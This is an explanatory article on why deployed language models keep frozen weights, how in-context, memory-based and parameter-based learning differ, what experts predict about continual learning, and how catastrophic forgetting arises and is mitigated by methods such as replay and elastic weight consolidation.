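# Frozen model weights and the absence of continual learning in deployed language models

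## What frozen weights are, and what a deployed model can still learn

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, even if millions of people use the model and correct its mistakes. Researchers call such weights frozen. A model with frozen weights lacks continual learning, at least in its weights. Continual learning means improving lastingly from a stream of experience after release, without losing earlier abilities.

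Many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a large obstacle, perhaps the largest, to AI that can do a whole job as a person does. Safety researchers worry about models that do keep learning after deployment, because much of their testing relies on the assumption that the model people use is the same one they examined.

### How the weights get their values

The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing units, "neurons" by loose analogy with the brain. A weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. The weights start out random, and training then repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The model receives a piece of text and predicts how it continues. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the prediction was. For each weight *w*, the training program works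 out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight that way:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss grows as *w* grows, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. Knowledge, such as what the model has learned about tax law, is stored jointly in many weights. Those weights also serve other purposes, so a change that adds one piece of knowledge can disturb another.

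Pretraining, the first and largest stage, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. According to the same review, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or automatic checks of mathematics and code. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at one moment, and release it.

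Mathematically, the update rule above could keep changing the weights for as long as someone supplied data. It stops because answering a question, which engineers call "inference", needs only the first part of the procedure, in which the model takes in text and produces a prediction. A live conversation usually provides no correct continuation to compare with the prediction, so the software computes no loss and leaves the weights unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, notes that a user who tells a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

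### One correction, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot which quarter a March invoice belongs to, and the chatbot answers "the first". Her firm's financial year begins in July, so the right answer is the third, and she tells the chatbot this.

Her correction enters the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. When she next asks about an April invoice, the software behind the chat page sends the model the whole conversation, including the wrong answer and the sentence about July. The model processes this input and correctly answers "the fourth". Its behaviour has changed without any change to its weights, because the same fixed function has received a different input.

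Anthropic's *Working with messages* explains that programmers who use Claude models through the company's interface must send the full conversation every time, because the interface is "stateless" and keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its models in the same terms. In an example from Moonshot AI's *Engage in multi turn conversations using Kimi API*, a user gives her age as 27 in one request, and the model has no trace of it in the next. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because it processes a transcript of them with each new request.

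A model can learn a good deal from its context. OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed in 2020 that a language model can pick up a task from text in its context, without fine-tuning. Several companies have since built models with context windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), and Transformer puts the upper figure at about 25 novels. But when the bookkeeper opens a new session on Tuesday, the transcript starts empty, and the model again puts the March invoice in the first quarter.

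The exception is a system with external memory. Software around the model saves a note, such as "financial year starts in July", in a database and places it in the context window when a later session begins. Tuesday's answer is then right, although the weights are still the same and the note is just more text in the input. If the software fails to save or fetch the note, the correction has no effect on later sessions. The note is also private, so a bookkeeper at another firm with a July year has to make the same correction.

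### Four levels and a notation

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort deployed systems by which part of them adapts. The baseline is a frozen system, which treats every query independently. In-context learning (CL1) accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it at the end. Storage-based learning (CL2) writes to an external store and draws on it in later turns or sessions. Examples include chatbot memory and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the context. Parameter-based learning (CL3) changes the system's parameters after release in response to what happens in use. A product can combine several of these types, as a chatbot with memory does with CL1 and CL2.

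Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" to describe a whole system, whereas "frozen weights" describes one part of it. An ordinary chatbot has frozen weights but is not a frozen system in their sense, because it adapts within a conversation.

The notation makes this exact. Number the sessions *s* and the turns within a session *t*, and let *z*ₛₜ be the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s*. The state can include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, the weights and other settings. After each turn an update mechanism produces the next state from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. The system draws its answer to a question *x* from

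*p*(· | *z*ₛₜ, *x*),

which is a probability distribution over all the outputs it could generate, given its state and the question. For a frozen system

*z*ₛₜ = *z*₀₀ for all *s* and *t*.

The state stays at its release value, so the distribution of answers depends only on the question, no matter who asks or when. Each answer is a random draw from that distribution, so a frozen system may give two different replies to the same question. A change in the distribution would be evidence of learning, but a single changed reply is poor evidence of it.

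It helps to simplify the state to three parts, *z* = (θ, *m*, *c*), with θ for the weights, *m* for the stored memory and *c* for the context. In a frozen system all three stay put. In-context learning changes *c*, which goes back to empty when the session ends. Storage-based learning changes *m* as well, and *m* survives. Parameter-based learning changes θ. Here is what happens to the question "Which quarter does a March invoice belong to?" once the bookkeeper has made her correction:

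| Level | Later in the same session | New session, next day | A user at a firm with a calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | first | first | first |
| In-context | third | first | first |
| Storage-based, private notes | third | third, if the software fetches the note | first |
| Parameter-based, separate weights per user | third | third | first |
| Parameter-based, one set of weights for all | third | third | possibly third, which is wrong |

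The two parameter-based rows assume that the weight update has already run successfully. The bottom row introduces a difficulty that has little to do with the learning mechanism. Both storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for everybody. Central learning spreads a useful lesson, such as a change in a widely used programming library, to users who never taught it, but it spreads a local convention just as easily. A system that learns centrally from its users therefore has to separate the lessons that hold generally from those that hold for one firm. Copies that learn separately are identical on release day but diverge as their users do, which is why the same authors want evaluators to study how behaviour develops over time.

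### Online learning, batch updates and new versions

The weights behind a product change when the company replaces the model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A developer may collect feedback from users, fine-tune a new version on that feedback, then test and release it, but the deployed model does not train while users are talking to it.

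In online learning, the weights change as new data arrive, with no training phase separate from use. Barez imagines a coding assistant whose weights shift whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months of use the weights differ from those anyone tested. IBM's *What is continual learning?* distinguishes online learning by its single pass over a stream of data, whereas ordinary batch training goes over a fixed dataset several times.

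Frequent batch updating differs from continual learning, though the two can look much the same to a user. At intervals ranging from hours to months, the developer trains a new checkpoint on recent user data, tests it and replaces the old one with it. The product keeps improving from use, but each checkpoint's weights are frozen while it is deployed. An ordinary new model version need not draw on user data at all. For example, the developer may have changed the architecture or the pretraining data and started again from random weights.

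A formula from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper that compares several ways of updating a model, helps to place these:

θₖ = *U*ₖ(θₖ₋₁, *D*ₖ)

An update operation *U* produces the system after stage *k* from the previous system and the new data *D*. The paper uses θ for whatever the update changes, including prompts and stored notes, but here it can stand for weights alone. In a weekly batch update, *D* is a week of conversations. If *D* is a single interaction, the process is online learning. A model trained from scratch does not fit the formula because it does not depend on the previous system.

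Online learning and batch updating differ by degree in how often the weights change. For safety, the larger difference is that a batch update can be tested between training and release. Testers have a fixed model to examine, even if only for an afternoon, whereas an online learner keeps changing while they test it. This difference shrinks if batch updates come so often that testing is reduced to a few automatic checks.

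Researchers disagree about whether batch updating counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that it does not, using a hypothetical programme in which Anthropic adds successful sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, to the training of a new model each month. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training.) The International AI Safety Report applies "continual" more loosely. It describes "continual fine-tuning" after release as a common way to keep models up to date without repeating pretraining, and describes abilities as accumulating over successive rounds. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases by the provider and one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither adapts the model continuously and autonomously. It is unclear whether they would also exclude an automated pipeline that retrains on live user data every few hours.

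### What counts as continual learning

A second dispute is about where learning takes place. In the narrow usage, only a change to the weights counts as learning. In a section of his essay titled "This Is Not RAG or Memory", Barez says that a chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking something up. Transformer also treats learning as, at its core, a model updating its weights.

The broad usage of "continual learning" also includes context and memory, so all three levels of the taxonomy above count. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, without specifying a mechanism. One of the taxonomy's co-authors replied beneath the essay that in-context learning, memory and parameter changes are all forms of continual learning. Barez also co-wrote the taxonomy, which appeared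 after his own essay. The two usages probably reflect different purposes more than a disagreement about how the systems work.

Researchers traditionally defined continual learning as learning task B without forgetting task A. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls this incomplete and instead proposes "increasing model competence as the world changes", by any mechanism. The objection seems right, since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Old knowledge also sometimes needs to be replaced. When a country changes its prime minister, the system should give up the old answer and leave its other knowledge alone.

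The choice of definition settles some arguments. The claim that deployed language models cannot learn continually is true of most of them under the narrow definition but false under the broad one, which leaves the question of how well they do it. The narrow definition marks a real difference for safety, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The broad definition is more natural for judging usefulness, since the bookkeeper wants the right quarter and has no reason to care where the correction is kept.

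A model's weights can change without the model learning anything lasting. In-place TTT (test-time training), a laboratory method that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes in its comparison, changes some of the weights while the model processes an input and resets them before the next, so nothing carries over. With external memory, the weights stay frozen but the lesson lasts. Persistence is a better test of continual learning than weight change, because it is what critics say today's models lack. By that test, a note that improves next month's work is a modest form of continual learning, while a correction held only in the context window stops counting when the session ends.

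### Why developers freeze weights

Developers keep weights frozen partly because of cost. With one set of weights and stateless requests, any machine that holds a copy of the model can serve any user. Separate weights for each user would mean storing and loading a different model for each. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the expense and technical difficulty of updating parameters often, or differently for different users, as a practical limit on methods that might otherwise suffice. Cost may become less of an obstacle, because developers can already attach a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares the memory each adapter needs to that of a short phone video. The models needed for a given level of performance are also getting smaller.

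Frozen weights also let people refer to a fixed version of a model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model identifier refers to one snapshot, that the company does not update the snapshot's weights or configuration, and that an improved version gets a new identifier. A firm that has tested its software against one version can keep using that version until the company retires it. A developer that finds a fault in a new checkpoint can restore the old one if it kept a copy. An outside evaluation stays valid until the next release.

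The promise does not cover the software around the model, including the filters that screen for unsafe content and the rules for drawing an answer from the distribution. This software can change under the same identifier, and Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. Barez adds that companies disclose little about how often they update the models people use. If a chatbot seems different from last week, the cause may be a replaced model, altered software, a stored note or chance. It is much less likely that the weights have learned from the user's own conversations.

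Frozen weights also give users some privacy. If the weights do not change during use, a medical detail that one person types cannot reach another person's answer through them. If the detail is stored in a database, an operator can delete it. Removing it from the weights would pose the same difficulty as removing a harmful pattern. The protection is partial because pretraining data may already contain personal information, and a developer that later trains a new version on stored conversations can put the detail into the weights. Freezing gives the developer time to filter those conversations first.

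Finally, updates can damage a model. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training after enough updates. Losing earlier abilities when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. It can weaken a model's safety as well as its skills, because the training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and developers have no reliable way to isolate it.

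## Do frozen weights hold models back? The arguments and the experts

A model with frozen weights is the same after six months of work at a firm as it was on the first day. People who build and study these models disagree about how serious a limitation this is. Some expect it to keep AI out of most jobs for years. Others, including senior people at the leading laboratories, expect longer contexts, better notes and frequent new releases to make up for most of it.

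### Patel's argument from practice

Much of the debate responds to *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual job a person can.) Patel (2025) begins with his own attempts to use models for work. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools that rewrote automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post, or drafted essays with him passage by passage. Language models should be at their best on these tasks, which are short and self-contained and have text as both input and output, but he scored the models five out of ten.

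Patel thinks a human employee is worth more than that mainly because she builds up context, examines her own failures and picks up small efficiencies as she practises, and less because of her raw intelligence. His editors became very good by noticing what held the audience's attention and what excited him, without anyone having to design a training programme for each part of their job.

The next premise is that a user has no comparable way to teach a model. A child learns the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who gets a new pupil after every mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. He argues that nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became, and that refining a prompt is the same kind of teaching.

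Patel considers two ways around the problem. A developer could train the model further by reinforcement learning, but someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of the job. A cleverer model might set its own exercises from a user's general remarks, though he thinks this sounds very hard. Alternatively, the software could keep notes. Claude Code, for example, summarises a long session and continues from the summary. Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

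Patel concludes that if all AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had said on the podcast that even then, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel disagrees. He thinks that without progress in continual learning, more data would change white-collar work very little.

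The saxophone analogy overstates the case, because a player learns movements that no text describes, whereas a transcript editor works on text. One of Patel's own examples also counts against him. When he rewrote a bad paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model had picked up something of his taste from a sample, and lost it when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Patel could save a set of such samples and load them at the start of each session. For the lost optimisation, he suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as programmers already do. Both fixes would probably help, but they require the user to know in advance which lessons are worth writing down, and a good employee does much of that unasked.

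Patel said he would bet at even odds that by 2028 an AI will do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts across websites and e-mailing people for invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He would also bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

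Only the second bet is about continual learning. He doubts an early date on taxes because an agent must work for hours before anyone can score the result, there is little recorded data of people using computers, and even simple-looking ideas take years to get working. The optimists could therefore win the tax bet even if models' weights stay frozen.

### The revision of December 2025

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI laboratories buy practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

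That dilemma is overstated, because a skill trained once serves every customer, so a developer might sensibly pay for it even while expecting on-the-job learning in two years. Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs consist largely of skills specific to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for each small task that comes up there every day.

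Patel also rejects the explanation that companies are merely slow to adopt new technology. He cites Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, who observes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. An equally capable AI should fit in even faster, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. Patel therefore takes slow adoption as evidence that the models lack ability. It is some evidence, but unclear responsibility could also slow adoption. Settled employment law already covers immigrants, and a firm can blame and dismiss them, while a firm that gives an agent access to its payroll has to work out who answers for the agent's mistakes.

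In the later essay, Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He thought a laboratory would probably release a feature in 2026 that it called continual learning and that counted as real progress, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In June he had also expected a broken early version to come first, but he had predicted a sudden jump in the models' value once someone solved the problem. By December he thought rivals would soon copy any advance. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from being deployed and the next thousand less.

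### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason for thinking that learning cannot stop at release, which they call the big world hypothesis. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, gives Javed's version in its announcement *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). It says that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best action for every situation.

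In a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton applied this to employment. He argued that people become useful at work by learning the particulars of their own situation, which nobody could have anticipated or taught them beforehand. A new employee, for example, has to find out what their particular clients like rather than what the average client likes.

An agent with limited capacity gains by adapting even if the world doesn't change. Suppose half of all firms start their financial year in January and half in July, and a bookkeeping model can store only one rule. If the rule is fixed, the model is right at half the firms. If it can replace the rule after one correction, it gets at least 199 invoices right at any firm with 200 a year. A larger model could store both rules, but someone would still have to tell it which one each firm uses.

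Earlier versions of the big world hypothesis imposed a limit on the agent's capacity. Under such a limit, the best agent keeps adapting and never settles on one solution. One might object that a big enough model would escape the limit. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025) addresses this objection by describing a setting in which the agent is limited whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment it has to deal with.

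Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator is far simpler than the world. It also reports that Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He thinks catastrophic forgetting can be entirely cured with ideas behind a method called continual backprop.

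The big world hypothesis is a good argument that a system has to learn after release, but a much weaker one that the learning has to happen in the weights. Sutton told Patel that a continual learner would put into its weights what language-model users now put in the context. The size of the world doesn't require this, and in the invoice example a one-line note is enough. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz replies that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model does not.

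### Poor generalisation, and the limits of the context window

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, blames poor generalisation instead. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does well anyway. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

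In a related argument, Sutton told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new cases. He thinks that when models do generalise, it is because researchers have fiddled with them until they did.

If this is right, unfreezing the weights would help less than hoped. A model doing one firm's bookkeeping might receive a few dozen corrections a year. A person can work out the principle from three of them, but a model that needs thousands of examples would learn little from the whole set, and training on it might damage the model's other abilities. Developers would then be leaving weights frozen partly because models learn so little from a day's work with the available methods.

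Byrnes makes the most direct argument that frozen weights in particular hold models back. In open-ended invention, such as founding a new science, each idea depends on earlier ideas that were themselves new. A person who does this for years ends up with a changed brain. A model with frozen weights would have to hold the entire new body of thought in its context window, and he does not think it would fit. He also does not think a model can acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating text from people who had it. According to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong post that collects expert views, Byrnes believes that roughly 90% of the brain's material learns from scratch during life. He thinks AGI will more likely than not be built on similar lines, with no division between training and use.

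A mathematician cannot use a library in a field she has never studied until she has spent months learning to think in its terms. Byrnes doubts that reading a long text into a context window can replace those months. If he is right, a model could not simply store its discoveries in a library and draw on them as scientists do. *Perspectives on continual learning* leans toward the same view for some kinds of learning, because models cope badly with many interdependent ideas in one context. The argument is serious, but its reach is narrow because few jobs involve founding a new science.

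### The case that the problem is easier than it looks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in July 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning would be less difficult than it seems. The quotation in *Perspectives on continual learning* does not describe that evidence. He gave a fuller argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, which discussed whether continual learning is necessary. He suggested that a model trained on enough text and enough practice tasks may generalise so well that a million-token context covers what it needs to learn on the job. He described making contexts longer as an engineering problem in running models that requires no research breakthrough.

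He acknowledged that models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees, and called this a real puzzle. His answer is that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and evolution. A model, unlike a baby, starts from random weights, so it needs far more data to reach the point where a baby begins. After that, it adapts quickly within its context.

Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, said in December 2025 that researchers would probably solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" the following year.

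Several writers think ordinary text files will provide most of the benefits of continual learning. Daniel Paleka's recipe, quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, is to use a long context, write all useful feedback to a file that the agent reads at the start, and move any part of that file that grows long to a separate "skill" file that the agent opens when needed. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, changed his mind in February 2026 after working with new coding agents. Before starting work on a new project, Claude Opus 4.6 would search his earlier ones, find that a dataset had needed a non-obvious cleaning step two months before, and plan for it. Ball could not see how this differed from what an engineer learns over weeks on the job.

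Samuel Hammond, an economist, gives a technical reason why context can stand in for weight changes. For each token in its context a model computes two lists of numbers, a key *k* and a value *v*, and stores them. To produce the next token it forms a query *q*, compares it with every stored key, and adds up the values in proportion to how well the keys match. In a simplified layer that combines a fixed weight matrix *W* with this lookup, the output is

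*Wq* + Σᵢ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (*W* + Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*.

The right-hand side is what the layer would produce with no context if the sum were added to its weights. So the stored context works like a weight update that lasts only as long as the context does. The equivalence is less exact in real layers, which also normalise the matches. Hammond expects developers to eventually compress the stored context into a small permanent change to the weights, but doubts that this will help much while new models keep arriving every few months.

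Notes help only if the model can tell when they apply. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that predicts notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, describes leaving models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. Experiments such as those in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* can test whether notes work as well as weight updates on the same material.

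Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but disagreed about how human learning differs from model learning. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting efficiently, and he saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning could not do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regarded these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He added that other weaknesses limited models more in most useful tasks. In June 2025, coding agents could not match what a human engineer could do in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. On that view, models with frozen weights could improve a great deal before the lack of on-the-job learning became their main limit.

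Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI itself to solve the problem. He put even odds on Patel's on-the-job learner arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, because he thinks AI that can program better than any human will speed up the research. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover how to build one that has it. A reader's reply beneath the December essay answers him reasonably well. The reader argues that automated researchers don't need that insight if they can do ordinary research several times faster, and that thousands of copies could pool their experience, so the group would learn a trade quickly even though each copy learns slowly. The reader makes an exception for war, because no one can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars, so AI would have to learn that skill from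 scarce experience.

### How much the experts' opinions are worth

*Perspectives on continual learning* also reports a survey, published as part of the LessWrong sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Ten people responded, most of them AI safety researchers or doctoral students, and one asked for their answers to be left out of the results. Every question was optional, and the organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort".

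Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three gave less than 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. The survey defines transformative AI as AI that can do, by itself, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

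The estimates differ partly because of how the question was worded. One respondent gave 40% for widespread agents but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost or security. Two complained that the definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Another thought the goal might be closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside the laboratories may already share a lot through common code and skill files.

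Seven answers cannot establish when a technology will arrive, and a larger sample would help less than one might hope, because respondents who mean different things by the term are answering different questions. The better-known forecasters also have a stake in the outcome. Amodei and Douglas may know of unpublished results, which gives their opinions some extra weight, but their company sells the models. Sutton and Javed run a company that aims to supply what they say is missing.

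Guesses about which missing ability matters most also have a poor record. Patel admits that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He concludes that work requires more than he had realised, and he expects to conclude the same around 2030, when the missing ability will be something other than continual learning. This should lower confidence in any theory that a single missing ability holds models back, including his. The experts can still show where they disagree, which is on whether text can convey the lessons of a job and how many examples a model needs to learn one.

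### The record since June 2025

Since Patel's first essay, models with frozen weights have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

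Revenue grew quickly too. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. It had since doubled to more than $40 billion, the Business Times (August 2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one unnamed source for Anthropic's figure of more than $65 billion. If these rates hold, the two companies will together take in over $100 billion a year.

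The effects on the businesses that buy AI are harder to see. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

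This record counts against the broad version of the claim, that without continual learning models would stay roughly as useful as they were in mid-2025. Greenblatt's view has held up better: other weaknesses were the main limit on many tasks, and developers reduced them by training new models. The broad version could still be defended by counting better memory and longer contexts as progress in continual learning, but that progress did not require the weights to change during use.

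METR's measurements are little evidence against a narrower claim, that no single model gets better at one firm's work over months as an employee does. Each task starts fresh and comes with its instructions, so a model can score well without remembering earlier tasks. The gains also came from replacing one frozen model with the next, which helps every customer at once but teaches the model nothing about a particular firm's clients. If the narrower claim is true, we would expect the flat profit figures, but other explanations fit them equally well. If programmers must still read and approve everything an agent writes, releases will lag behind coding activity however well the agent learns.

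### The dated predictions

Most of the forecasts have yet to fall due. Those for 2026 had nearly three months left in early October.

| Forecast | Due | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken: an agent does a person's taxes on request, gathering the receipts itself | end of 2026 | Open. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks and say little about this one |
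| Douglas: a satisfying solution to continual learning | end of 2026 | Open. Anthropic still documents its models as fixed snapshots, so success would have to rest on notes and context |
| Patel: a laboratory releases something it calls continual learning | end of 2026 | Open, and easy to meet, since the label is most of the test |
| Mowshowitz: skills and context prove good enough, and this becomes clear | within a year of February 2026 | Plausible for coding, unclear for other work |
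| *AI 2027*: the leading developer updates its model's weights daily | early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Patel: even odds on taxes for a small business, start to finish | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo: even odds on human-like learning on the job | end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Patel: hundreds of billions in revenue after significant progress on continual learning, but not full automation | 2030 | Revenue is running ahead of this, with weights still frozen |
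| Patel: even odds on human-like learning on the job | 2032 | Not yet due |

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is not in the table because he gave only a rough timeframe. In October 2025 he listed continual learning among several problems that he said would take about a decade to work through.

People may never agree on whether Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution came true. Given Ball's experience with Claude Opus 4.6, someone who counts notes as learning could call the prediction correct, and someone who requires the weights to change could call it wrong. Patel's video editor is a better test because it doesn't depend on how the AI learns. A company could give an AI and a new human editor the same work and feedback for six months, then ask their manager which of them needs less correcting.

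## Why new training damages old knowledge

Training an AI video editor on each day's feedback, the obvious way to make it keep learning on the job, risks catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, in a volume on the psychology of learning, and called it "catastrophic interference".

### Forgetting with two weights

For example, suppose a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with weights that start at (1, 1). Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model already produces. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0), but the model outputs 1.

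Suppose we now train on B alone, with half the squared error as the loss, ½(*w*₁ − 3)². Its slope is *w*₁ − 3 for the first weight and zero for the second, because B's second input is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight moves from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and so on towards 3. The second weight stays at 1. At (3, 1) the model gets B right, but its answer to A has risen from 2 to 4. Training didn't correct this because it never computed A's error.

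The model can solve both tasks. It gets A right wherever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 and B right wherever *w*₁ = 3, and these two lines cross at (3, −1). Training on B alone moved the weights to the nearest point on B's line, which is not on A's.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, reaches the crossing. The loss becomes ½(*w*₁ − 3)² + ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². The first step again takes *w*₁ to 2, and A's answer rises to 3. In the second step, B's error pushes *w*₁ up and A's error pushes it down by the same amount, so *w*₁ does not change. A's error also lowers *w*₂ to 0.5. Further steps bring the weights to (3, −1).

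Replay needs the old data, though, and a firm that adapts another company's model usually has no copy of the original training data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists storage and the privacy risk of keeping raw samples as drawbacks of replay. Some methods generate imitation samples instead of storing real ones. The most thorough form of replay is to discard the network and train a new one on old and new data together. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), this is the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data, and each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

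### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to do without the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed recording how much each weight matters to the old task and then penalising changes to the important ones. Training on B minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · *F*ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

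Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after task A, and λ sets how much A counts relative to B. The importance *F*ᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it measures how sharply A's loss rises when weight *i* moves and all the others stay still. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to A.

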